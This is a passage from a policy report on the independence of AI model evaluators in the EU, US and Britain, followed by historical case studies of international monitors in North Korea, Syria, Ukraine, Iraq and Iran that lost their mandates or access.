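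The Commission cannot repeal its own powers without a vote by the European Parliament and the member states. They have already delayed another part of the Act, on high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That delay does not cover the rules for general-purpose models. But a Commission that lost interest could leave those models unevaluated without any change to the law, because article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate them but does not require it to.

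### Market access in place of consent

The EU doesn't need a treaty with the United States to make these demands, because companies accept its rules in order to sell to people and businesses there. A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined €600 million for refusing access. Losing the EU market for a year would cost it up to €4 billion in sales.

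The larger threat is harder to carry out because European companies would lose tools they rely on, while the developer's rivals abroad would keep them. Europe also wants the models for its own defence. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, while OpenAI had offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reports that Anthropic wanted to share Mythos more widely, but the White House had rejected its plan to add several dozen organisations.

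ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, finally got access to Mythos at the start of June. Within weeks the American government banned foreign users from Anthropic's latest models, and Virkkunen raised the matter with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA obtained Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners.

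ENISA wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in European systems but had no legal right to it. The AI Office's position is stronger, but the June ban shows how the US government could still obstruct it. A developer's staff, internal records and unreleased models are mostly in the United States. If the US government forbade a company to send some of them to Brussels, the company would risk a European fine for refusing the AI Office or an American penalty for complying. It would probably obey the US government, which can send police to its offices, and then argue that it had not intentionally refused the AI Office.

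The EU's AI Act generally applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so it may never cover a model that the developer uses only internally, like one of those in the Hugging Face attack, or supplies only to American organisations. A developer could also respond to strict enforcement by withholding its most capable model from Europe, though an agent running on it could still attack European computers.

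Companies have reasons not to go that far, since they would lose sales to competitors that accepted the rules and they need European customers' trust. For a widely sold model, control over market access is probably the strongest source of influence any government outside the United States has. It gives a government much less influence over a secret model, which may also be the most dangerous one.

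### Pressure from Washington

President Trump has long objected to European fines on American technology companies. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a separate competition law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act would almost certainly bring the same response. The Commission therefore has to consider the risk of American tariffs, or another ban on access to models, before it punishes a company for refusing an evaluation.

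The Commission's public reply has been firm but conciliatory. When the June ban took effect, it said that export controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Virkkunen called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk, in APA's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Enforcement then began on schedule. Both Chinese and American companies were questioned, which makes it harder to portray the Act as an attack on the United States.

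In October Virkkunen predicted that the risk of serious incidents would soon change the minds of countries now unwilling to regulate AI. She may be right, as several American states have begun their own investigations. Cooperating with state officials could help the AI Office in the United States, though a state cannot overrule a federal export ban.

### When a government promotes or buys what it tests

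All three governments want something from the companies they examine. The American centre, CAISI, belongs to a department whose main mission is economic growth. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that the centre also helps the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, assess AI tools for agencies.

Government purchasing of AI is the lesser problem, because a customer that hasn't yet bought a product has good reason to want honest tests. Once agencies depend on a model, though, a report that it is unsafe embarrasses the officials who chose it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. The War Department has expertise in military uses of AI, but it is also a customer, so the move could replace one conflict of interest with another.

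Britain has a similar conflict. On the day it renamed AISI in February 2025, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Two government pilots have since used advanced models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. If Britain lost access to such models because of a harsh AISI report, the government would lose a defensive tool as well as the chance to test them. AISI's criticism of Mythos 5 suggests that this risk has not silenced it so far.

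In Europe, by contrast, the American and Chinese companies that Virkkunen regulates have an excuse to call her biased against them, because she says Europe's priority is to build its own models so that it does not depend on theirs. The Commission could answer them by holding Mistral, a French developer, to the same tests and publishing the results.

Publishing reports is a useful protection in all three places because outsiders can then compare what a tester found with what its government did next. The American centre has stopped releasing its reports, so this comparison is no longer possible there. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and in November the White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about it.

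## United Nations and OSCE monitors whose mandates were not renewed

The White House could silence the American AI centre because the centre answers to nobody else. A single member with a veto can end an international monitor whose mandate expires unless renewed, even though the monitor answers to many governments.

Between 2017 and 2024, Russia ended three monitors by blocking renewal of their mandates. Each had reported on Russia's own conduct or on forces that Russia supported. Two of them involved bodies outside the UN Security Council, namely the OPCW (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons), which oversees the treaty that bans those weapons, and the OSCE (Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe), a forum of 57 states.

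| Monitor | Task | What renewal needed | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, 2009–2024 | Report breaches of sanctions | Nine Security Council votes and no veto | Eleven states acting outside the UN |
| OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017 | Name those behind chemical attacks in Syria | Nine Security Council votes and no veto | The OPCW alone |
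| OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, 2014–2022 | Observe security and ceasefires | Consensus of all 57 states | No single successor |

### The Panel of Experts on North Korea

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and set no end date. Its *Resolution 1874* (2009) asked the Secretary-General to appoint a panel of up to seven experts, later eight, to monitor the sanctions for an initial period of one year. The Council then renewed the panel annually. Without a renewal, the panel would therefore expire while the sanctions stayed in force.

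The resolution also required a final report at least 30 days before the mandate expired, so members had usually just read the Panel's findings about themselves and their allies when they voted on its future.

The Panel often needed to investigate Russia and China, and both had nationals on it. Green, Gowan and Ungar explain in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (2024) that it always included an expert from each permanent member of the Council, plus Japan and South Korea. The experts were supposed to be independent, but diplomats doubted that all of them were. In 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report. According to PISM's *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further* (2024), Russia and China also limited the Panel's funding and made it hard for the experts to investigate on their territory.

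Under this arrangement, a finding that survived objections from the Russian and Chinese experts was much harder to dismiss as Western propaganda. Most states accepted the reports as impartial, and banks and customs services relied on them.

In September 2023 North Korea began shipping weapons to Russia for the war in Ukraine, in breach of the sanctions, and the Panel started to investigate. In its cautious March 2024 report, the Panel noted that the scale of the trade was hard to establish and mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had also used a North Korean missile system. Russia vetoed the Panel's renewal that month.

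Three of the Panel's experts went to Ukraine in April, a few weeks before its mandate ended, to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv. According to press accounts cited in MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), they identified the missile as a North Korean Hwasong-11, which Russia could not legally have acquired.

### What the negotiators offered Russia and China

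The United States drafted the 2024 renewal and went through five versions in under a month. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), China asked the Council to drop the Panel's midterm report and wanted the Council's sanctions committee to endorse each Panel report before the Council received it, while Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire every year unless the Council renewed them. The committee works by consensus, so China could have blocked any report it disliked.

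The Americans refused these demands but made several concessions:

- The midterm report would become confidential, and other UN members would get only an oral briefing on it.
- The sanctions committee would report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, as China had asked.
- The Council would declare itself ready to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025.
- South Korea had wanted the text to confirm that the Panel could report on individual missile launches. The final draft asked the Panel only to keep the committee "informed" of violations.

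On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted for the draft and Russia voted against it. China abstained despite the concessions, although it had supported renewal in each of the previous two years. Green and colleagues report that the United States, Japan and South Korea had hoped China would restrain Russia, but Chinese diplomats said they lacked the leverage.

When a monitor's mandate comes up for renewal, a party under scrutiny can demand concessions in exchange for its vote, and the monitor's supporters cannot tell whether concessions would secure it. The Americans' agreement to a weaker Panel was sensible if Russia would have settled for one, but it gained nothing if Russia had already decided on a veto, as many diplomats later concluded. Such concessions can also become the starting point for the next negotiation. Perhaps for that reason, the governments that now monitor the sanctions have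 asked the Council to restore the Panel in its old "strength and structure", in a statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026).

The sanctions are still binding, and the sanctions committee can still gather evidence, but Russia or China can stop it from even inviting a briefer. In May 2026 the committee had no chair because Council members had not agreed on how to divide such posts, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

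### The argument over a time limit on sanctions

Russia argued that the sanctions no longer fitted the situation, put a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans and had failed to achieve their aims. It said a yearly vote would force the Council to reconsider them. China agreed.

By April 2026, after twenty years of sanctions, North Korea had a few dozen nuclear warheads, according to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. South Korean officials believe the sanctions slowed the programme, which is plausible but difficult to prove. Because the sanctions have no end date, the United States, Britain or France can block relief indefinitely, whatever the other Security Council members think. In 2021 China circulated a draft resolution to ease the sanctions for humanitarian reasons, but the Council never adopted it.

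Russia's proposed time limit on the North Korea sanctions would have replaced that problem with a worse one, since any permanent member could then have ended the sanctions within a year by vetoing their renewal. This had already happened in Mali, where the UN sanctions had an expiry date and Russia vetoed their renewal in August 2023. The veto also ended the panel of experts that had reported on the Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary force. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) treats the proposed time limit as a step towards dismantling the North Korea sanctions.

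Russia could also have had a review without an expiry date. Resolution 1874 already committed the Council to reconsider the measures in light of North Korea's compliance, and the American draft added a deadline for doing so. Russia had some reason to find this offer inadequate, because a review changes nothing unless members agree on what to do next.

The best reply is that objections to the sanctions don't justify ending the Panel. If sanctions harm civilians and miss their target, the Council needs somebody to document it, and the Panel had itself pointed out where humanitarian relief was needed. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that Russia also accused the Panel of spreading "biased information". That might have justified changing how the Panel worked, but hardly abolishing it.

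Russia's opponents said it wanted to hide its purchases of North Korean arms. They had an interest in making that claim, but the timing supports it. Russia voted to renew the Panel in March 2022 and March 2023, and the arms shipments began six months after the second vote.

The Council could have limited the damage in 2009 by making the Panel's mandate last as long as the sanctions, though Russia and China might not have accepted that. It could also put time limits on the measures that hurt civilians most and leave the arms embargo open-ended. Or it could adopt a rule that reverses the effect of a veto, as in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

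### The team that replaced the Panel

Some Western states wanted the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to create a new monitoring body. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough members would support it, since many regard North Korea as a distant problem. In October 2024 eleven states instead set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

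The MSMT has published three reports:

- In May 2025 it reported that North Korea had sent Russia up to 9 million rounds of ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024.
- In October 2025 it covered North Korean hacking and the IT workers who earn money for the government abroad.
- In September 2026 it estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, and that they had earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

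Russia and China can no longer keep findings about themselves out of the published text, as they sometimes did at the UN. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) warned that MSMT members might still soften their findings to protect trade with China or to help American talks with Russia over Ukraine. The members have not obviously done so. Their first report was about Russia and their third located most of the workers in China, but outsiders cannot see what the eleven governments left out.

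The team has less access to information than the Panel had, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. The Security Council had urged every state to cooperate with the Panel, yet only a few dozen regularly reported on how they applied the sanctions. States have no duty to answer the MSMT, so it relies mostly on its members' information and on public sources. Its first report attributes many claims to an unnamed "participating state". One such state supplied the figure of 9 million rounds, while independent researchers had estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for the main calibres over a longer period. Both figures could be right, because they cover different kinds of ammunition, but readers cannot check the higher one.

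The MSMT has tried to be fair to the countries it names. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) says the team warned 35 countries before publication and included replies that contained new, substantive information.

The MSMT's legitimacy is a harder problem, because every member is an ally or close partner of the United States. North Korea called the third report illegal and rejected any third-party investigation of its foreign relations, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). North Korea would not have welcomed any monitor, but the doubts of neutral governments matter more, because sanctions depend on enforcement at those governments' own ports and banks. Security Council Report found that some Council members seem to give the MSMT less authority than a body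 with a Council mandate, and suggested that the MSMT admit more states and explain its methods better.

So far the clearest response has come from governments that were already convinced. In October 2026 the eleven members and the EU welcomed new sanctions over North Korean hacking and overseas labour. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) attributes those sanctions to the United States, Australia and the EU itself.

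### The vetoes over chemical attacks in Syria

During Syria's civil war, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those responsible. The JIM blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, three with chlorine and one with the nerve agent sarin, and Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas.

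The first renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), in 2016, came late. Uruguay's ambassador recalled that the JIM could not operate for six months and lost many experienced staff, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Investigators with a month left on their contracts look for other jobs, so uncertainty about renewal can damage a monitor even if its mandate is eventually renewed.

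The Council voted four times on the next renewal:

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One more year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | One more year, with attention to methods | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Russia's alternative | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | Thirty more days | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia vetoed the first, second and fourth proposals, each time with Bolivia also voting against. Its own draft fell well short of nine votes.

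The JIM was due to report on 26 October on the sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April. Russia wanted the Council to read the report before voting on renewal. Reviewing work before extending a contract is normally reasonable, but here it would have let Russia decide the JIM's future after learning whom it blamed. Britain objected for that reason, and Egypt wanted the extension kept separate from the contents of any report. The JIM blamed the Syrian government, even though it knew that Russia could end its mandate three weeks later.

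Russia also criticised the JIM's methods. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, and they lacked a complete record of who had handled the evidence. These were real weaknesses, and several members that were not defending Syria wanted improvements. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* records that the second American draft partly addressed their concerns. Russia's alternative would have asked investigators to visit the town and the Syrian airbase covered in the same report, which would have reopened the finding.

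Japan then proposed extending the JIM's mandate by 30 days. Under its draft, the Secretary-General would have had 20 days to suggest changes to the JIM's structure and methods (United Nations, 2017). Russia had complained about exactly these things but vetoed the draft, which is the best evidence that it had other reasons for wanting the JIM to end.

### How states moved the investigation to the OPCW

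Russia's veto applies only in the Security Council. The treaty that bans chemical weapons has its own governing body, the Conference of the States Parties, in which each of 193 members has one vote. Britain and its allies used it to replace the JIM:

1. In May 2018 they asked for a special session, which needs the support of a third of the members, or 65 states.
2. The Conference met in The Hague on 26 June. If members cannot reach consensus, the treaty lets two-thirds of those present and voting decide. Abstentions do not count.
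3. On 27 June, 82 states voted for Britain's proposal and 24 against. With 106 votes cast, it needed 71.
4. The decision told the OPCW's staff to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, where the fact-finding mission had confirmed or thought likely that an attack took place and the JIM had not reported on it.
5. In November 2018 members approved a budget that paid for the work, over Russian objections.
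6. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. In April 2020 it blamed Syria's air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah. It later attributed further attacks to the government, and one to Islamic State.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame. The treaty doesn't mention naming perpetrators, so this was a serious legal objection. Supporters replied that the Conference has a general duty to oversee compliance, and it is hard to see how it could do that without asking who had broken the ban.

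The General Assembly had already found a way around the veto. On 21 December 2016, while the JIM was still at work, it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM). The IIIM collects and preserves evidence of the worst crimes in Syria and prepares files for prosecutors. It has no yearly expiry date. Voluntary donations funded it at first, but the regular UN budget has paid for it since 2020, so the Assembly still has some control over its funding. The OPCW decision of 2018 also requires staff to preserve their information and give it to the IIIM, so evidence can remain available after the body that gathered it has closed.

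### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

In March 2014, three days after Russia annexed Crimea, the OSCE's members agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. Ukraine wanted the monitors, but the OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia also had to agree to the mission and to every extension. Russia declared at the start that the mandate did not cover Crimea, and the monitors never got in.

The OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine grew to several hundred international monitors, who published daily reports on the fighting in the east between government troops and Russian-backed forces. They counted explosions and listed heavy weapons, but generally did not say who had broken a ceasefire. This caution may have helped the mission get its mandate renewed, though it frustrated readers who wanted to know who was responsible.

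Russia had even more control over a smaller OSCE mission on its side of the border, because the mission needed both Russia's invitation and its vote. Ukraine and Western governments wanted observers along much more of the border, but Russia allowed them at only two checkpoints. The other states kept renewing that arrangement because otherwise there would be no observers there. Russia refused another extension in September 2021, five months before it invaded Ukraine.

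The larger mission evacuated its international staff after the invasion. On 31 March 2022 Russia blocked its renewal, and the mandate lapsed that night. The monitors had already left, so the lapse didn't stop any patrols, but it closed an organisation that could have returned to monitor a ceasefire. Russian-backed forces detained several of the mission's Ukrainian employees, whom a valid mandate might not have protected, and courts in occupied territory later sentenced three of them to 13 or 14 years in prison.

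Other bodies took over parts of the work. The OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, created in 1991, lets a group of states send experts to investigate human rights abuses without needing consensus. Forty-five states used it in March 2022 with Ukraine's support, and three experts reported the next month that Russian forces had committed clear patterns of violations. The UN Human Rights Council, which decides by majority, voted 32 to 2 to set up a commission of inquiry. These investigators mostly examine events after they happen, whereas the OSCE had hundreds of people observing the front line every day.

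### Limits of moving a mandate

States can move a mandate to another body only if that body has authority over the subject. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, which gave the OPCW a claim to investigate chemical attacks there. No treaty organisation oversees UN sanctions on North Korea, so the General Assembly was the only obvious alternative within the UN. China warned that an Assembly monitor would intrude on the Security Council's responsibilities.

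The monitor's supporters also need enough votes. Britain won with the votes of 82 of 193 members because so many others abstained or were absent. A similar result on North Korea might have been legally enough, but a narrow majority would have given the new monitor little authority over governments that had not supported it.

A large majority in the Conference could order the OPCW's own staff to investigate, but it could not make Syria give them access. Syria refused to deal with the new team, so the investigators had to rely on interviews, satellite images and samples that others had collected. Syria began to cooperate more fully with the OPCW only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

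Transferring the power to investigate to another body does not transfer the power to punish. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, the first time it had done so to any member. But binding UN sanctions would have required approval from the Security Council, where Russia could still veto them.

Moving a mandate to another body also takes time. More than a year passed between the end of the North Korea Panel and the MSMT's first report. In Syria, 19 months passed between the JIM's closure and the start of the OPCW team's work. During that time, in April 2018, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma. The OPCW did not name the Syrian air force as responsible until January 2023.

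## Weapons inspections in Iraq and Iran

Russia was able to end the bodies monitoring North Korea and Syria because their mandates expired unless the Security Council renewed them. If a monitoring body's mandate has no expiry date, the state it checks cannot wait for a failed renewal vote to end the monitoring, but it can still stop cooperating.

After the Suez war of 1956, the UN General Assembly sent a peacekeeping force, UNEF, to Egypt's border with Israel and set no date for it to leave. On 18 May 1967 Egypt formally withdrew its consent to host the force, and Secretary-General U Thant agreed the same day to pull it out. Nearly all the soldiers had gone by 13 June, according to UN Peacekeeping, but 15 died in the war that broke out on 5 June.

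Critics blamed U Thant for giving in so quickly. He replied in the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967) that the force had depended on Egypt's consent and could not function without it. Egyptian troops had already moved into the zone it patrolled, two countries were about to bring their soldiers home, and Israel refused to host the force on its side. A delay might have given diplomats a few more days, but the peacekeepers could not have held their posts against the Egyptian army.

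### Iraq and the reverse veto

The UN Security Council gave its inspectors in Iraq much stronger legal powers. Its *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, was binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A new Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect those programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme.

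UNSCOM's mandate had no expiry date, and neither did the ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil. The ban would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming, so any permanent member could keep it in place by using its veto (a "reverse veto"). MERIP (1995) pointed out that the conditions were also vague, so each permanent member could interpret them in its own way.

UNSCOM's weapons inspections in Iraq were meant to be short but went on until 1998. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, and inspectors were to remove them within 45 days of the Security Council approving a plan. UNMOVIC, which later replaced UNSCOM, reports in its review *Observations and Lessons Learned* that many Council members and inspectors thought the work might take no more than a year.

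Iraq was mostly to blame for the delay. It hid its biological programme for years, and it secretly destroyed weapons along with the records that could have proved their destruction. But the reverse veto also weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq complained that whatever it did, the inspectors would want more. A government that expects to stay under sanctions even if it complies has little to gain from opening its files. Meanwhile, the stalemate left ordinary Iraqis with a ruined economy.

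The pressure did lead to some disarmament. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and Iraq halted some hidden missile projects once regular monitoring was fully running. According to UNMOVIC's review, Iraq resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC had an interest in judging inspections favourably, but American searches after the 2003 invasion also found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

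### How the inspectors lost access in 1998

Iraq stopped inspections of new sites on 5 August 1998 and banned the monitoring of known sites on 31 October. It relented in November under the threat of air strikes, but UNSCOM reported in December that Iraq was still obstructing its work. The UN withdrew its inspectors just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq that month. Iraq then said it would not discuss their return until the sanctions ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

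The mandate did not change. For almost four years, the inspectors had a legal right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time but could not use it. In *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* (Blix, 2000), Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, explained to his trainees that Iraq had always been able to deny access physically because the UN had sent unarmed inspectors, not an occupying army.

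The bombing was a response to Iraq's obstruction, but it left Iraq with no inspectors. Governments that threaten force to support a monitor may gain it access, as they had in November, but if they carry out the threat, the monitor can lose whatever access it still has.

### Spying through the inspections

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for the December strikes. The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio traffic of the services that hid Iraq's weapons. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material.

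Officials argued that Iraq had only itself to blame, since the people guarding its weapons also guarded the regime. This was a fair defence of the interceptions, because the weapons inspectors could hardly have learned how Iraq concealed things without learning something about how it protected its president. It did not justify using the interceptions to pick bombing targets.

In March, a second report described US conduct that was harder to defend. According to the Washington Post's account, summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians installed a system in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and hid antennas in it that picked up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM did not know, and the communications had nothing to do with its mandate. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors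 Spy On Iraq?* said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told.

UNSCOM was vulnerable to this because it borrowed almost all its resources. Governments lent and paid nearly all its headquarters staff and inspectors, and a few governments provided most of this support. An inspector paid by Washington may be honest, but Iraq had no way to check, and after January 1999 it had evidence for a complaint it had made for years. AI developers have a milder version of the same worry, that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals.

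### The redesign

The Council asked a panel led by the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, what to do next. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was unlikely to recommend abolishing inspections. In March 1999 it proposed a system at least as intrusive as the old one, but with UN employees as inspectors wherever possible.

The Council adopted most of this in December 1999. *UN Resolution 1284*, reproduced by the Arms Control Association, replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted for it, and China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained.

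| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent and paid by governments | Mostly UN employees |
| Money | At first, government contributions and frozen Iraqi assets | A share of Iraq's oil revenue |
| Equipment | Largely donated | Could buy its own |
| Electronic eavesdropping | Used, with American equipment | Ruled out by Blix |

The UN Charter forbids UN employees from taking instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) allowed experts paid by another employer only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval. Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, which it needed to find hidden sites, but Blix said his staff would examine it critically before using it.

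The change led to a loss of experienced staff. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for the new posts.

According to *U-N Iraq Arms Inspections* (Ardery, 2000), the UN staffing rules were meant to answer Iraq's complaints about spies. Iraq rejected the resolution anyway and let inspectors in only in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. Independence removed Iraq's best excuse for refusing inspections, but Iraq apparently still had reasons to refuse them.

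### Why Iraq paid but had no control

Resolution 1284 made Iraq liable for the full cost of the inspections. This resembles the auditee-pays model, except that Iraq could not withhold payment because it never held the money.

The arrangement came from the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil despite the sanctions. Under the UN Security Council's *S/RES/986 (1995)* (1995), buyers paid the full price into an account that the UN controlled. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme describes how it later divided the revenue. For every $1 billion of oil, the shares came to:

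- $720 million for food, medicine and other humanitarian imports
- $250 million for victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait
- $22 million for the UN's administrative and operating costs
- $8 million for weapons inspections

Iraq had no say in the inspectors' share of the oil revenue, their budget or their pay. It could have stopped selling oil, but it would have had to give up $720 million of imports to deprive the inspectors of $8 million. Iraq had some power over the programme because it chose its customers and extracted illegal surcharges from many of them, but this gave it no influence over the inspectors, who were paid from the same account whoever bought the oil.

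American banks similarly pay for their examiners through a compulsory fee. But the Security Council could seize a share of Iraq's income only because Iraq had lost a war and was under a trade embargo, so it would be hard to fund inspections in a powerful country this way.

The redesign protected UNMOVIC from one other source of pressure. If Iraq cooperated for 120 days, the Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time. The suspension would end automatically on the fifth working day after UNMOVIC's chairman or the head of the IAEA reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise, so Council members sympathetic to Iraq could not have vetoed the sanctions' return. Iraq never earned a suspension, so this arrangement was never tested.

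### A mandate that outlived its work

UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted more time, but the UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March 2003, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

Two permanent members of the Security Council, not Iraq, ended the inspections this time. They had insisted on inspections for 12 years, and ended them by invading. The Council did not formally close UNMOVIC until June 2007, so its mandate remained in force for four years while it had nobody in Iraq.

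### What Iran has agreed to

The IAEA's mandate in Iran is also open-ended. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons, Iran must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks that Iran does not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agreement has been in force since 1974 and lasts as long as Iran belongs to the NPT. Lawful withdrawal from the treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify leaving.

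The safeguards agreement gives Iran some control over which inspectors it admits. The IAEA proposes inspectors by name and needs Iran's consent to each one. Iran can object at the start or withdraw its consent later, and the IAEA then has to propose somebody else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's director general can refer the matter to its 35-state Board of Governors. Most governments would want a right like this over people who visit sensitive sites. But it also lets a state remove inspectors because they know its programme best, and the IAEA cannot easily prove that this was the reason.

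IAEA inspectors used to check mostly the material and sites that a state had declared. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium while under ordinary safeguards. The IAEA therefore drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives it more information and lets it visit undeclared places, sometimes at a few hours' notice. The protocol also changes the default for appointing inspectors, so that a state accepts a proposed inspector unless it objects within three months.

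The protocol is optional. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it until 2006, then again from 2016 under its 2015 nuclear deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Because Iran never ratified the protocol, it could stop applying it whenever it chose.

### How Iran withdrew its cooperation

President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and from 2021 it cut back the monitoring.

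| Date | What Iran did | What the IAEA lost |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring | Short-notice visits to undeclared places, and access to recordings from some cameras |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 cameras | A continuous record of activities such as making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| September 2023 | Withdrew its consent to several inspectors | About a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran |
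| July 2025 | Suspended cooperation by law | Inspections without the approval of Iran's top security council |
| November 2025 | Ended an agreement on how to resume inspections | Agreed procedures for returning to the sites |

Iran presented several of these steps as responses to Western pressure. For example, it took down the cameras as the Board was censuring it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Each step made the next one easier, because there was less monitoring left to lose. Iran never had to cancel its safeguards agreement.

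The largest loss of access came from an attack on Iran. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA had to stop its inspections, and at the end of the month it decided to remove its inspectors for their safety, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that nothing could suspend the safeguards agreement.

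In Cairo that September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for new inspections. Iran declared the deal over ten weeks later, on 20 November, the same day the Board passed another resolution demanding information.

### The position in late 2026

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By November the IAEA had not entered the bombed sites for more than 16 months. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station from 12 to 15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). But they have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about before the first war.

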